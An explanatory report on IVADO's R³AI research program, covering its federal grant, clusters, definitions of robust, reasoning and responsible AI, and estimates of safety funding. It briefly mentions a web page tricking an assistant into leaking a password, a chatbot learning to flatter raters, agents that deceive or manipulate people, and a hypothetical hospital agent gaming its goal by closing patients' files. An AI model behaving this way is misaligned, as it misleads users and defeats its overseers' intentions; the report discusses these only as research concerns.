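# IVADO's R³AI program on robust, reasoning and responsible AI

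## IVADO, the federal grant and how the program is organized

R³AI is a seven-year research program on artificial intelligence that five Quebec universities run through IVADO, a consortium based in Montreal. The name stands for "robust, reasoning and responsible" AI, or roughly, AI that copes with unfamiliar conditions, can explain its outputs and meets ethical and social standards. In April 2023, the Canadian government announced a grant of C$124.5 million for the program. Ten research groups, called clusters, work on subjects ranging from brain science to supply chains, and one of them works on AI safety.

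That mix raises the questions of what "responsible AI" means in the program, judging by the work done under that name, and how much of the program supports research on AI safety. The answers depend on three overlapping terms that IVADO and its funder do not always use in the same way.

AI safety research is work to find, understand or prevent harmful behavior by AI systems. Some of these harms already happen, as when a chatbot repeats a racial stereotype or a malicious web page tricks an AI assistant into leaking a password. Others are catastrophes that have not happened, such as people losing control of a very powerful system. IVADO assigns both kinds to its safety cluster, along with the deliberate misuse of AI by criminals, terrorist groups and "rogue states". Some researchers use "AI safety" only for catastrophic risks, and under that narrower definition less of the work in R³AI would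 count.

Alignment is the part of safety research concerned with getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. This is hard because developers train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system may learn to pursue the stand-in instead. A chatbot rewarded for answers that people rate highly, for example, may learn to flatter them. An aligned system can still do harm if its user intends harm, as a fraudster does. The Canada First Research Excellence Fund's public summary of the grant, *Université de Montréal*, uses "misalignment" in a different sense, to mean a poor fit between the way organizations deploy AI and the ethical, social and legal setting. A hospital triage tool that worked exactly as its designers meant, but that nurses distrusted and ignored, would be misaligned only in the summary's sense.

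Responsible AI has no agreed definition. The term mostly concerns whether people and organizations build and use AI fairly and lawfully, who answers for its errors, and whether the communities it affects have a say. In its award notice, IVADO (2023) explained the word "responsible" as "ethical and inclusive". Responsible AI overlaps with safety, because a biased model is a problem for both. But a team can do much work on responsible AI, in law or in consultation with patients, without studying how an AI system misbehaves. The word was also used politically at the program's launch, when the Government of Canada (2023) presented the grant alongside its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, then a bill before Parliament, which was to make Canada home to "the most responsible and trusted AI in the world".

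### IVADO, Mila and IVADO Labs

Université de Montréal and two neighboring schools, Polytechnique Montréal (engineering) and HEC Montréal (business), founded IVADO, the Institute for Data Valorization, in 2016 with an initial focus on big data. Université Laval, in Quebec City, and McGill University became institutional partners for R³AI, and IVADO changed its governance to include them. Université de Montréal still leads IVADO, and its vice-rector for research, Marie-Josée Hébert, chairs the board. IVADO's *Governance* also lists board members from the research offices of the other four universities and from companies and public bodies, including the National Bank of Canada and Google. IVADO had 48 operational staff in 2023, but the researchers in its clusters hold their posts at universities and hospitals.

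Many of those researchers also belong to Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning (the method behind today's chatbots), founded it as a research lab in 1993, and it became a separate non-profit in 2017. Mila now has more than 1,200 researchers, including over 140 professors, most of them from the universities that make up IVADO. In October 2024, Bengio was still scientific director of both organizations, according to the slides of IVADO's *R3AI Research Regroupements Forum* (2024).

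Mila and IVADO are funded separately, however. Colleret and Gingras (2020), in *L'intelligence artificielle au Québec*, traced C$144 million in public money promised to Mila by the Quebec government and through a federal AI strategy administered by CIFAR, a research non-profit. The R³AI grant may therefore not have funded a safety paper by a Mila professor in an R³AI cluster, and only the paper's funding statement can confirm whether it did. Colleret and Gingras also argued that a small circle of researchers and industrialists promoted AI to governments, advised them on it and then came to manage the funds. Their study predates R³AI, so it covers the setting in which the program arose, not how IVADO has run it.

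IVADO Labs is a third organization, a non-profit founded in October 2017 that builds AI systems for companies. In publicity for a trade event, it called itself "the leading independent AI Lab in Canada", with over 140 staff. The Quebec government promised it C$35 million in 2019. The federal grant summary names IVADO Labs as the leader of R³AI, but describes it as Université de Montréal's institute for AI research and transfer, which fits IVADO. The name is almost certainly a mistake, since every other account of the award puts the consortium in charge, and IVADO appoints the program's leaders and issues its calls for proposals.

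### How the federal grant works

The Canada First Research Excellence Fund (CFREF) supports a university's strategy for a whole field, unlike an ordinary research grant, which supports one professor's project. The federal government created the fund in 2014. The Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council administers it for the three federal research councils, and it pays out about C$200 million a year.

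The Canada First Research Excellence Fund's *Application process* sets out the rules for the 2022 competition. A university could lead only one application but could be a partner in any number. It filed a letter of intent and, if invited, a full application. International experts assessed the full applications, and panels compared them. A selection board then made recommendations to a steering committee of research council presidents and deputy ministers, which made the final decisions. Grants run for seven years, have no set size and cannot be renewed. Up to a quarter of the money may go to the indirect costs of research. The deciding factor among strong proposals was their potential for world-leading research in areas of "long-term economic advantage for Canada".

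Some of the funder's conditions help to explain R³AI's theme and why equity, diversity and inclusion (EDI) and Indigenous engagement appear throughout the program. Every applicant, whatever its field, had to include the social sciences and humanities, supply an EDI action plan, and either include research with Indigenous peoples or give a reason for leaving it out. A past winner returning with a similar subject also needed a "bold, new vision" and could not simply continue its earlier project. This applied to IVADO, which had received C$93,562,000 in 2016 for "Data Serving Canadians", a program on deep learning and optimization, as one of 13 awards in the Government of Canada's *Canada First Research Excellence Fund* (2016). A second bid on AI therefore needed a new theme and a substantial social component, and "responsible" AI helped to supply both. The rules were not the only reason for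 the theme, since Montreal researchers had already drawn up their own declaration on responsible AI.

Eleven initiatives shared about C$1.4 billion in the 2023 round. R³AI received the fifth-largest award, about 9% of the total (Government of Canada, 2023). The four larger awards went to the University of Toronto for automated laboratories (C$199 million), McGill for RNA medicine (C$165 million), Dalhousie University for ocean and climate research (C$154 million) and the University of Calgary for child health (C$125 million). IVADO expects contributions from partners to bring its total to C$500 million over the seven years.

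Federal lists show that Dalhousie and McGill each led a winning CFREF bid in both 2016 and 2023. This contradicts the consortium's claim, made after the award in IVADO's *Towards a better digital future* (2023), that it and Université de Montréal were the only organizations to have won CFREF grants twice.

### From the bid to the ten clusters

Work on the bid began in autumn 2021. Université de Montréal submitted it on August 31, 2022, with the other four universities as partners. IVADO's notice *Robust, reasoning and responsible AI* (2022) describes the submission as a "letter of intent", but letters of intent had been due in April, and August 31 was the deadline for full applications. IVADO presented the project to the selection committee on January 17, 2023, and learned in confidence a month later that it had won. The public announcement came on April 28, and about 250 people attended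 the launch on June 9.

Setting up the research itself took more than another year. On March 27, 2024, IVADO (2024) named 35 researchers to co-lead the clusters. It had chosen them through several months of consultation with its academic members and other AI researchers, considering gender, ethnicity, discipline and career stage as well as expertise. The clusters presented their research plans at a public forum on October 3, 2024, nearly a year and a half into the seven-year program. Some clusters also used the forum to invite other researchers to propose projects.

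| Cluster | Name | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | AI and neuroscience | Functions of conscious thought, such as causal reasoning, as a model for AI |
| R2 | Machine learning | Learning algorithms and decisions under uncertainty |
| R3 | Natural language processing | Language systems that people can guide; prejudice in such systems; Indigenous narratives |
| R4 | Implementation science and responsible governance | Adoption of AI, trustworthy software, models of governance |
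| R5 | Ethics, EDI and Indigenous engagement | Ethical questions, sources of bias, joint work with communities |
| R6 | Molecules and materials | Discovery of drugs and of materials for energy storage |
| R7 | Environment | Climate change and loss of biodiversity |
| R8 | Healthcare systems | Development, use and assessment of AI in health care |
| R9 | Supply chains and mobility systems | Forecasting and planning that withstand disruption |
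| R10 | AI safety and alignment | Controllable systems that follow their designers' intentions; prevention of misuse |

The safety cluster seems to have been a late addition. In the 2022–23 annual report, which IVADO wrote in the second half of 2023, chief executive Luc Vinet still spoke of nine clusters, and the themes Hébert listed in the same report correspond to R1 through R9. Neither safety nor loss of control comes up in IVADO's notice of the 2022 application or in the federal grant summary. The reason for adding a tenth cluster can only be inferred, but Vinet recalled in the annual report that Bengio had signed an open letter in March 2023 on the dangers of unbridled AI development, and he took the warning as proof that R³AI was timely.

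The clusters' rosters overlap so much that membership is a poor guide to how much work a cluster does. IVADO lists three co-leaders and twelve other researchers for the safety cluster, and six of those twelve co-lead a different cluster. For example, Siva Reddy of McGill co-leads the language cluster, and Audrey Durand of Université Laval co-leads the one on molecules and materials.

The first phase of the clusters ends with 2026. For the second, from March 2027 to February 2030, IVADO (2026) has offered up to C$20 million to between 8 and 12 clusters, and this time teams must compete for it. Each will have a single principal investigator, with up to three deputies, in place of a group of equal co-leaders. Clusters in the first phase could hold their own calls for projects after they had started; IVADO's *Our answers to your most frequently asked questions* rules this out for the second,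 so applicants must define all their projects at the outset. The winning clusters must between them cover all ten existing themes, and IVADO may add up to three more. Safety therefore keeps its place as a theme until 2030, although the guidelines do not reserve a sum for it. (In the news item that announced the call, IVADO (2026) wrote "Security" where the guidelines have "safety". The theme is the same.)

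### Changes of leadership

Bengio, the program's best-known safety researcher, was IVADO's first scientific director and the main architect of the R³AI idea. In October 2023 the consortium gave him four co-directors and a scientific advisor, Aaron Courville, a machine-learning researcher at Université de Montréal. Bengio stepped back in March 2025 to become special advisor and founding scientific director. According to IVADO's *Yoshua Bengio to Take Over as Special Advisor and Founding Scientific Director* (2025), the change was meant to give him more time for research on "AI security" and for his work on global AI policy. Some of his safety work is presumably outside R³AI, but he remained on the program's scientific committee and continued to co-lead its safety cluster.

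Courville filled in at first and became scientific director on April 30, 2025. In March 2026, Christopher Pal of Polytechnique Montréal joined him as interim co-scientific director for scientific and international activities. Foutse Khomh, a software engineering researcher at the same school, had previously held that post. Pal is another co-leader of the safety cluster, and Courville and Khomh are both on its list of researchers. People with a stake in safety research have thus been close to the program's scientific decisions from the start. This is some evidence that they have influence, but it doesn't show how IVADO divides its money.

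IVADO also has a new chief executive. Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin took over from Vinet, a physicist who led IVADO through the bid and the first phase, on September 1, 2026. Her previous employer, the Montreal research center CIRANO (2026), had announced the start date in June. De Marcellis-Warin specializes in risk management at Polytechnique Montréal, where she studies how organizations adopt and govern AI. She also contributed to the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI, the city's earlier statement of principles. When she arrived, teams had already filed their letters of intent for the second phase. Full proposals were due on November 19, and IVADO plans to notify applicants on February 5, 2027.

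## What the program's documents mean by robust, reasoning and responsible

In its guidelines for the second phase, IVADO still gives the program's goal as AI systems that are "more robust, capable of reasoning and responsible". Those three ideas date from the 2022 application. IVADO has since changed what it means by them, slightly for "robust" and a good deal for "responsible", and it seems to have added the word "safety" only after winning the grant.

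IVADO wrote most of its definitions to win the grant, announce it or attract partners. They are good evidence of what IVADO intended and wanted to emphasize at the time, but weak evidence of what its researchers do, since a team can study safety without the documents mentioning it, or mention safety on a web page and study something else.

### The definitions in date order

A week after Université de Montréal filed the application, IVADO described AI systems that had trouble "adapting to an unknown environment". It promised a new kind of AI that would consider causes and inspire confidence on both ethical and technical grounds.

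The undated federal grant summary, the Canada First Research Excellence Fund's *R3AI*, describes two problems with AI: it is not robust enough in unfamiliar settings, and its deployment fits badly with its social and legal surroundings. Neither problem is about reasoning, which seems to have been part of the proposed solution to the first. The applicants hoped that working with neuroscientists would narrow the gap between AI and human intelligence, and that the resulting systems would cope better with the unexpected.

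By the day of the award, "reasoning" was a separate goal. IVADO (2023) named three "essential characteristics" of AI: it should rely on "sound models and applications", be "explainable, causal and modular", and be "ethical and inclusive". The first is hardly a definition, since everyone wants sound models. According to IVADO, at the launch in June 2023 Bengio defined each R in terms of a failing of current AI.

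The next texts date from early 2024. IVADO's *The future of AI will be robust, reasoning and responsible* (2024), a notice of an interview with Vinet and Bengio, returns to the gap between artificial and human intelligence but doesn't define the three terms separately. IVADO's brochure *Moteur d'une IA robuste, raisonnante et responsable* (2024), published under both men's names, gives fuller definitions. The vision page on IVADO's website in December 2026 keeps much of the brochure's content.

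| | Application notice, September 2022 | Federal grant summary | Launch, June 2023 | Brochure, early 2024 | Vision page, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Adapts to an unknown environment | Works in uncertain "out-of-distribution" settings | Adapts to new and unfamiliar data | Adapts quickly and suitably to new contexts | Same as in 2024 |
| Reasoning | Takes account of causes; is better explained and closer to human intelligence | No separate definition; work with neuroscientists to narrow the gap with human intelligence | Is not an inscrutable black box | Understands the world; can explain its decisions and how it reached them | Same as in 2024, with algorithms that imitate the brain |
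| Responsible | Earns trust on ethical grounds; is as free as possible from bias | Deployment that serves equity, diversity and inclusion; solutions built with users, underrepresented groups and Indigenous Peoples | Does not carry or amplify human biases | Does not discriminate; concern about lost jobs and environmental cost | Ethical, inclusive and equitable; concern about environmental cost, the labor market and representativeness |

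In the brochure, Vinet and Bengio wrote that AI had no capacity to understand the world and could not explain its decisions. By December 2026, IVADO had dropped the claim that AI had no such capacity and asked only that AI "develop its understanding of the world".

### Robust

This is the easiest of the three words to define exactly. Let P stand for the conditions that supplied a model's training data and Q for the conditions in which people later use it. For a diagnostic model f, err_P(f) is the probability that f gives the wrong diagnosis for a patient drawn at random from P, and err_Q(f) is the same probability for Q. The gap between them is

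err_Q(f) − err_P(f)

If the gap is close to zero, the model does about as well in the new place as in the old one. The grant summary's phrase "out-of-distribution" describes cases where Q differs from P.

In an invented example, engineers at hospital A train a model f to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Doctors at A use a portable scanner for patients too ill to leave their beds. Many of these patients have pneumonia, so f learns to treat the look of a portable scan as a sign of the disease. Among 1,000 new patients at A, 100 have pneumonia. The model misses 10 of them and raises 40 false alarms, so err_P(f) is 50/1,000, or 5%.

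Hospital B also has 100 cases among 1,000 patients, but its staff use the portable scanner for whole wards, regardless of how ill the patients are. At this hospital, f raises 120 false alarms, mostly on portable scans of people without pneumonia, and misses 30 cases, mostly among people scanned on the fixed machine. These 150 errors make err_Q(f) 15%, so the gap is 10 percentage points.

More data from A would not have helped, because the shortcut works at A. Suppose a second model, g, ignores the type of scanner and errs on 8% of patients at A and 9% at B. Someone who tested both models only at A would buy f, which is the worse choice for B. (With samples of this size, g's gap of one point could easily be chance. The ten-point gap could not.)

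The gap alone can also mislead. A program that declares every patient healthy errs on 10% of patients at both hospitals, so its gap is zero. It even has a lower error rate than f at B, because a plain error rate counts a missed pneumonia the same as a false alarm. If one missed case counts as much as ten false alarms, f scores 420 at B and the program that declares everyone healthy scores 1,000, where lower is better. A claim of robustness therefore means little without the error rates themselves, the weight given to each kind of error and a description of Q.

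IVADO's later wording, about AI that adapts "quickly and appropriately to new contexts", fits a slightly different property. Suppose the staff at B label 500 of their own scans, engineers retrain f on them, and the new version errs on only 6% of patients. The system has adapted, but f itself was not robust, and its mistakes affected B's first patients. IVADO's definitions allow for research both on models that work in new contexts without changes and on models that learn from a few new cases.

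The clusters specified what their own work should be robust to when they presented their plans in October 2024. According to the slides of IVADO's *Forum des Regroupements de recherche IAR3* (2024), the environment cluster wanted models that generalize across space, time and biological diversity, and gave forests in Canada, Panama and Brazil as examples. The supply chain cluster wanted models that withstand changes in the data, and it also wanted decisions that hold up under uncertainty. A company can make such decisions without such models, for instance by keeping spare stock in case a forecast is wrong.

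The safety cluster asked how to improve out-of-distribution generalization for AI agents in the physical world, with simulated driving as a test case. It also asked why neural networks are so vulnerable to deliberate attack. An attacker searches for conditions in which f fails, so robustness to attack depends on the largest err_Q(f) over all the conditions the attacker can create. A model could do equally well at two hospitals and still fail on an image altered to fool it. The grant summary's "uncertain" settings do not obviously include that case.

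### Reasoning

IVADO uses "reasoning" for several properties, and a system can have one without the others. Its English texts use both "reasoning AI" and "reasoned AI", although a reasoning system draws inferences, while a reasoned decision is one that comes with reasons.

The first property is a model of how the world works, particularly of causes. In the hospital example, f has learned only that portable scans and pneumonia go together at A. A causal model would represent the reason, which is that severe illness leads doctors at A to choose the portable scanner. It would therefore imply that changing the scanner doesn't affect a patient's lungs, and that the type of scanner is a poor guide to pneumonia at any hospital that chooses scanners differently. This is the most plausible basis for the claim in IVADO's 2022 notice that AI with "aspects of causality" would be "far more stable and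 robust". Causal models can also guide action, which gave the environment cluster a further reason to want them. A park manager who knows only that two species are declining together doesn't know which one to protect first.

Whether people can understand a system's explanation is separate from whether the system models causes correctly. Anyone can follow a printed scoring card that adds two points for a portable scan, but the card contains the same mistake as f. A system could also have an accurate model of causes spread over millions of numbers that nobody can read. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how they reached the answer. In October 2024, one of the safety cluster's questions was when people should not trust a language model's explanation of itself. IVADO's requirement that AI "be able to explain its decisions"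 is too weak unless the explanation must also be true.

Christian Gagné, an engineering professor who directs Université Laval's data institute, set a higher standard when the award was announced. In Université Laval's *Vers une intelligence artificielle robuste, raisonnante et responsable* (2023), he said that researchers wanted to know what happens inside black-box systems so that they could design better ones and certify them before use. The supply chain cluster had a more modest aim and was willing to give up a little optimality for results that are more stable and easier to interpret.

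"Modular", a term from the award notice, describes a different property. A modular system is made of parts that engineers can recombine, though each part could still be opaque. The language cluster also wants its stores of knowledge to be modular.

Finally, neuroscience is a source of methods, not a property of AI. IVADO's neuroscience cluster plans to formalize the functions of conscious thought, which it says include generalization to new contexts, causal reasoning and metacognition (thinking about one's own thoughts). On its vision page, IVADO also claims that algorithms modeled on the brain will make AI easier to deploy and trust. It gives no argument for this, and the claim doesn't follow from its other statements. People often give wrong accounts of why they did something, so algorithms modeled on the brain might well be more robust but no easier to explain. Researchers would have to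 test for each property separately.

### Responsible

At the start, "responsible" mostly meant unbiased. In September 2022 IVADO promised innovations "as free as possible from bias of any kind" and close work with Indigenous communities and underrepresented groups. In a second announcement on the day of the award, IVADO (2023) made preventing "potential dangers of AI systems" a central task, and its only example was built-in bias. Bengio raised bias again at the launch. IVADO's English account calls the problem "lack of accountability", which is odd, because a biased hiring program can have an owner who answers for it. The French word *responsabilité* covers both accountability and responsibility, which may explain the label.

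In the grant summary, the applicants emphasized adoption. They promised a "science of AI adoption" that would address responsible deployment, support equity, diversity and inclusion, and develop solutions in real situations with the people who would use them. Lyse Langlois, a Université Laval professor who helped prepare this part of the bid, wanted ethical reflection to begin before design. In the Université Laval article, Langlois cited ChatGPT as an example, saying OpenAI had released it without taking the time to assess and reduce its effects on society.

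IVADO's current vision page also mentions jobs and the environment. Vinet and Bengio had already warned in early 2024 of disappearing jobs and a "very high" environmental cost. The list on the vision page ends with "and so on", which leaves the definition open to almost any social concern.

The word "responsible" also covers the people who do the research. In its action plan for 2025–2030, IVADO (2026) calls equity, diversity and inclusion a structural condition of the program. The plan describes harms that AI systems cause, such as discriminatory results in employment, housing and justice, the exploitation of Indigenous data, and algorithms that misgender people. Yet only one of its five lines of action deals mainly with the content of AI research. The others concern recruitment, workplace culture, the measurement of progress, and data on representation.

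IVADO's guidelines for the second phase make a similar distinction. Applicants must recruit fairly and remove barriers within their teams. Where relevant, they must also audit models and datasets for bias, gather representative samples and involve the communities most affected. IVADO believes that diverse teams do better research, and such teams may well notice problems that others miss. But a diverse team can still build a biased model, so hiring figures don't show whether the AI is fair.

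The applied clusters define "responsible" in other ways. For the supply chain cluster, a responsible decision is a good compromise between customers, suppliers, employees, shareholders, the public and governments. For the environment cluster, responsible AI considers the needs of affected communities. That cluster's slides show members of the Łíídlı̨ı̨ Kų́ę́ First Nation and a site before and after a fire. These aims are compatible, but progress on one is not progress on another. For example, a delivery schedule that balances the interests of shareholders and drivers is not evidence that a medical model works equally well for women and men.

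### Two meanings of "misalignment"

The grant summary uses "misalignment" to mean a poor fit between AI and its setting. IVADO says the safety cluster works on misalignment between human intentions and the AI system's behavior. The triage tool that nurses distrust and ignore is misaligned only in the first sense.

An ethical problem can also arise from a lack of testing. A hospital might tell an AI agent to shorten its waiting list, after lawyers have approved the agent and nurses and patients have helped to plan it. If the agent shortens the list by closing the files of people who have not called back, the hospital has an ethical problem. More consultation would probably not have prevented it, because somebody needed to test what the agent would do.

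A bad fit with the setting calls for legal advice, consultation, staff training or a decision not to use the system, while a system that pursues the wrong goal calls for changes to its training, limits on what it can do and tests of its behavior. The grant summary never mentions AI safety or catastrophic risk, so its use of "misalignment" is not evidence that the federal government funded alignment research from the outset.

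The safety cluster's definition brings the two meanings closer together. IVADO places misalignment "at the heart of many current harms", including violations of the rights of marginalized groups, and of a possible loss of control over very powerful AI. The claim about current harms is debatable, because a hiring model that imitates a company's past decisions may discriminate by doing exactly what its designers asked for. It is misaligned only if they also wanted it to be fair but didn't say so. If misalignment is defined that broadly, work on bias is alignment research, and "responsible" AI is already partly about safety.

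### Whether safety was in the plan from the start

The Canadian government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a body for research on the risks of advanced AI, on November 12, 2024. In *Mobilizing for safe AI* (2024), published the next day, IVADO described its commitment to "enhanced governance and safety practices" as an integral part of the R³AI vision. It added that it had been committed to AI safety research since its inception.

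This view has some merit. Anyone who knew only the three Rs could have guessed much of the safety cluster's plan, which includes unfamiliar conditions, explanations and harmful bias. The language cluster similarly aims to make AI systems "subject to moral principles", in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots. Language was already among the program's themes in April 2023, and IVADO wrote in March 2024 that the clusters would carry out the program set out in the application, so the language cluster's aim may date back to 2022. Many safety researchers would also share Langlois's complaint about ChatGPT.

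In the November statement, IVADO describes safety research very broadly, giving "algorithm reliability, data protection, and ethical governance" as examples. Data protection is largely about what people do with information, and nearly every careful AI project aims at reliability. If all of this counts, the claim to have worked on safety since 2016 is almost impossible to refute, and readers learn little from it about research on harmful behavior by AI systems.

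The annual report, which still counted nine clusters, and other texts of the time suggest that the safety cluster was added later. IVADO's announcement of April 28, 2023 mentioned nine research groups and named eight, none of them on safety. On the day of the launch, the Government of Canada acknowledged concerns about advanced generative AI and cited its proposed law in response. It presented R³AI as a source of responsible design and adoption in drug discovery, health care and climate policy. The brochure of early 2024 gives the number of clusters as both "9" and "ten", which suggests that the plan was changing around then. IVADO's list of March 2024 has ten, with safety as the tenth.

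IVADO's accounts of the program's origins fit this order of events. Vinet later wrote, in the opening remarks to IVADO's 2023–24 annual report, that the plan was "conceptualized before the advent of major language models", which are the main subject of the safety cluster. On its vision page, IVADO says R³AI came from "real-world experience, rather than an abstract prediction". In its work with partner organizations, it had found AI inflexible, unable to justify its decisions and adopted with too little thought for the consequences. This account describes disappointing products but does not mention dangerous ones.

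An omission from a summary of a few hundred words proves little about the full application, which would have been far longer. The omission is more telling because it continued after Bengio signed the open letter of March 2023, when Vinet had an obvious occasion to mention safety research in the plan. In IVADO's *2022-2023 activity report*, Vinet instead mentioned the contributions that the plan expected from all fields of knowledge, including the humanities and social sciences.

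Most likely, the application contained several elements of safety research, and IVADO added safety as a separate subject between the second half of 2023 and March 2024. This introduced new concerns about misuse by criminals and hostile states, loss of control and, in IVADO's *AI safety and alignment*, agents that might deceive and manipulate people. IVADO's definitions of the three Rs do not cover these problems very well. An AI system that writes fraudulent emails equally well in French and English is robust and could explain every choice to its owner, so only the word "ethical" rules it out. And if a powerful system had the wrong goal, robustness would make it more dangerous, because it would keep pursuing that goal competently in new conditions.

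IVADO's texts were still inconsistent about safety in 2026. In the June guidelines, IVADO explains the requirement to cover all ten themes, including safety, as part of its "commitment to CFREF". Either the full application went further than its public summary, or IVADO took on the commitment later. In the same guidelines, IVADO encourages proposals that serve Canada's national AI strategy, including its priority of "safe, trustworthy, and responsible AI". Six months later, the vision page still did not contain the word "safety", so an applicant who relied on it would not have learned that the theme was compulsory.

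## How much money and how many posts reach safety research

If the ten clusters share their money equally, the safety cluster receives about C$430,000 a year, or 2.4% of the federal grant. Including professorships, fellowships and small projects raises the share to about 3%. A looser definition of safety research raises it to between 7% and 11%, and the loosest counts the whole grant. These are estimates, because IVADO publishes totals for its programs and seldom says how much goes to each subject.

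### The grant and the half-billion

On the day the C$124.5 million grant was announced, IVADO also forecast that the program would bring in C$500 million in total for research, teaching and knowledge transfer. HEC Montréal's *IVADO's R3AI project receives $124.5 million grant from Canada First* (2023) attributes the difference to the "leverage effect" of the partners.

By early 2024 the forecast had grown to C$570.5 million, according to IVADO's brochure. This consisted of the grant (about 22%) and C$446 million from the five universities and about 150 research centers, companies, public bodies and non-profits. IVADO calls the partners' share "financial contributions" but doesn't break it down by contributor or purpose in the brochure.

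Some of IVADO's other income is for research with companies and AI adoption. In its 2023–24 annual report, IVADO counted C$24.3 million in research projects with companies since April 2023, including C$8.4 million from the companies themselves. The Quebec government also promised C$8 million until 2026 to speed up the adoption of AI. A manufacturer that pays for better sales forecasts, for example, may bring IVADO closer to its half-billion but doesn't add to safety research, so the grant is the better base for a percentage. An equal cluster share would be only 0.5% of C$570.5 million.

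### An equal split between ten clusters

The same annual report gives the clusters a budget of C$30 million over seven years and the equivalent of six full-time staff. That is 24% of the grant. The rest has to cover professorships, fellowships, training, events, IVADO's own staff and the indirect costs of research. The estimate for one cluster is short:

C$30,000,000 ÷ 10 clusters = C$3,000,000

C$3,000,000 ÷ 7 years = about C$429,000 a year

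C$3,000,000 ÷ C$124,500,000 = 2.4% of the grant

The equal split is an assumption, because neither the annual report nor the guidelines for the second phase gives an amount for any single cluster. There are reasons to expect unequal shares. IVADO's published rosters have about 210 places, 15 of them in the safety cluster and 32 in the supply chain cluster. If the money were divided by place, safety would get C$2.1 million, or 1.7% of the grant. But experiments on large language models need a lot of computing time, unlike the work of a cluster of lawyers and philosophers, so safety could get more than the tenth that an equal split would give it.

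IVADO's guidelines for the second phase set an indicative limit of C$1.95 million per cluster, which allows a rough check of the equal share. IVADO hasn't said whether the C$20 million for that phase is part of the C$30 million. If it is, C$10 million was left for the first phase, or C$1 million per cluster, and a safety cluster that won the maximum in the second phase would end up with C$2.95 million, almost exactly the equal share. If the C$20 million is new money, the safety cluster could get C$3 million plus C$1.95 million, which is 4% of the grant.

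The figure could also be lower. If only eight clusters cover the ten themes, one team might have to combine safety with another subject. If that team spent half of C$1.95 million on safety, and the first phase provided C$1 million, the total would be just under C$2 million, or 1.6%. The plausible range for the safety cluster is therefore about 1.6% to 4%, with the equal split near the middle.

Even the maximum funding, C$650,000 a year, supports only a fairly small group. IVADO suggests that clusters spend 78% of their budgets on salaries and professional services, which would pay for about six postdoctoral researchers at C$80,000 each. The suggested 10% for equipment, including computers, is C$65,000 a year, which is little for research on large models. IVADO expects teams to look for other funding too.

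### Narrow, middle and broad counts

Counting only the safety cluster leaves out related work elsewhere. A middle definition of safety research adds work on governance, interpretability (why a model produces the outputs it does) and the robustness of AI agents. At the October 2024 forum, the safety cluster said its work was linked to four other clusters: machine learning, language, governance, and molecules and materials.

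The last of these does not belong in the count because a new antibiotic doesn't make AI safer, even though the work may well share a method with safety research. According to the forum slides, IVADO's safety and molecules clusters both planned to use GFlowNets, neural networks trained to produce many different good candidates instead of a single best one. The safety cluster wants to generate candidate explanations, while the molecules cluster wants to generate candidate molecules.

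The other three clusters are partly about safety. Two of the five goals IVADO lists for the governance cluster fit well: methods for building trustworthy and safe AI, and forms of governance that can withstand the risks of "increasingly powerful AI". The rest are mainly about fair processes, business models and what makes people adopt AI. Researchers in the language cluster want systems that follow moral principles, but they also study Indigenous narratives about land. The machine learning cluster works on more transparent and robust algorithms, and also on learning methods in general. Counting half of each cluster as safety research is crude, but it fits these descriptions better than counting all or none of it.

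The broad definition includes everything IVADO calls robust or responsible. This covers all of IVADO's projects, since it chooses them for their contribution to R³AI.

| Definition | What it includes | Over seven years | Per year | Share of grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Safety cluster | C$3 million | C$0.43 million | 2.4% |
| Middle, low | Safety cluster and half of machine learning, language and governance | C$7.5 million | C$1.07 million | 6.0% |
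| Middle, high | All four of these clusters | C$12 million | C$1.71 million | 9.6% |
| Broad, clusters only | All ten clusters | C$30 million | C$4.29 million | 24.1% |
| Broad, whole program | The entire grant | C$124.5 million | C$17.8 million | 100% |

*Estimates, assuming an equal split between clusters.*

The estimate varies about fortyfold between the broadest and narrowest counts, far more than it does with any assumption about how the clusters divide their money. The broad count isn't very useful, because it would include a project to map giant trees in Panama with drones as safety research. The middle count is more informative, but it doesn't clearly separate safety research from other work. Thirteen of the safety cluster's 15 members also belong to at least one other cluster, and they make up half of the machine learning cluster's 18 members. If someone in both clusters studies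 how a chatbot can be fooled, either cluster might pay.

### Does research that improves AI in general count?

Much of the middle count is for work that would make AI more capable as well as safer. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues argued that researchers and companies can pass off capability improvements as safety improvements. They tested dozens of language models on knowledge and reasoning and combined each model's results into one capability score, using the weights that best captured the differences between models. Then they checked how closely that score correlated with the models' results on well-known safety tests.

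Scores on many safety tests rose closely with capability, including those on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. A larger model will probably do better on such a test even if nobody has worked on safety, so a higher score is poor evidence of safety research. Tests of social bias followed capability much less. If safety research is judged by how separate it is from capability, work on bias qualifies better than some work with "truthful" or "robust" in its title, which is a problem for people who would leave bias out. The models tested are long out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

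For example, R³AI includes a project by Saurav Jha, a postdoctoral fellow at Polytechnique Montréal, who is developing ways to keep training large models on new data without making them forget what they learned before. According to IVADO's summary, the methods are meant to serve the themes of machine learning, language, and AI safety and alignment. They should help models cope with changed conditions, where some failures are dangerous, but any company that sells a chatbot also wants models that can do this. If companies would pay for this work anyway, public money for it adds little to safety.

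There is still a case for counting this work as safety research. A diagnostic model that fails at a second hospital harms patients, and a more robust one harms fewer, whatever else it can do. Some safety also requires ability, since a system that misunderstands an instruction can't follow it. A correlation across existing models doesn't show that safety and ability will always improve together. Finding out when one improves without the other is safety research, and it may require the same experiments. A university team of a few people is also unlikely to speed up the leading companies by much, so the usual worry about making AI more powerful is weaker here.

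These points justify counting a robustness project that measures harmful failures and compares models of similar ability, but not every project that aims to improve performance on unfamiliar data. IVADO's budget doesn't show which projects qualify, because that depends on what each team measures. A strict reader could drop the machine learning and language clusters and keep half of governance, which would lower the middle estimate to C$4.5 million, or 3.6% of the grant. The narrow count is also open to question, since the safety cluster's goals include better generalization to unfamiliar conditions.

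### Professors

The counts of new professors overlap. At the time of the award, Polytechnique Montréal said IVADO would support hiring 48 professors, eight of them at Polytechnique. The annual report for 2023–24 counts 21 arrivals in those two years. According to IVADO's *Professors shaping the future of artificial intelligence in Canada* (2025), the cohort "will include more than 40 people", 30 of whom had already been appointed. The 21 are almost certainly among the 30, because both figures describe the R³AI phase of the same program and adding 21 to more than 40 would give well over the 48 planned.

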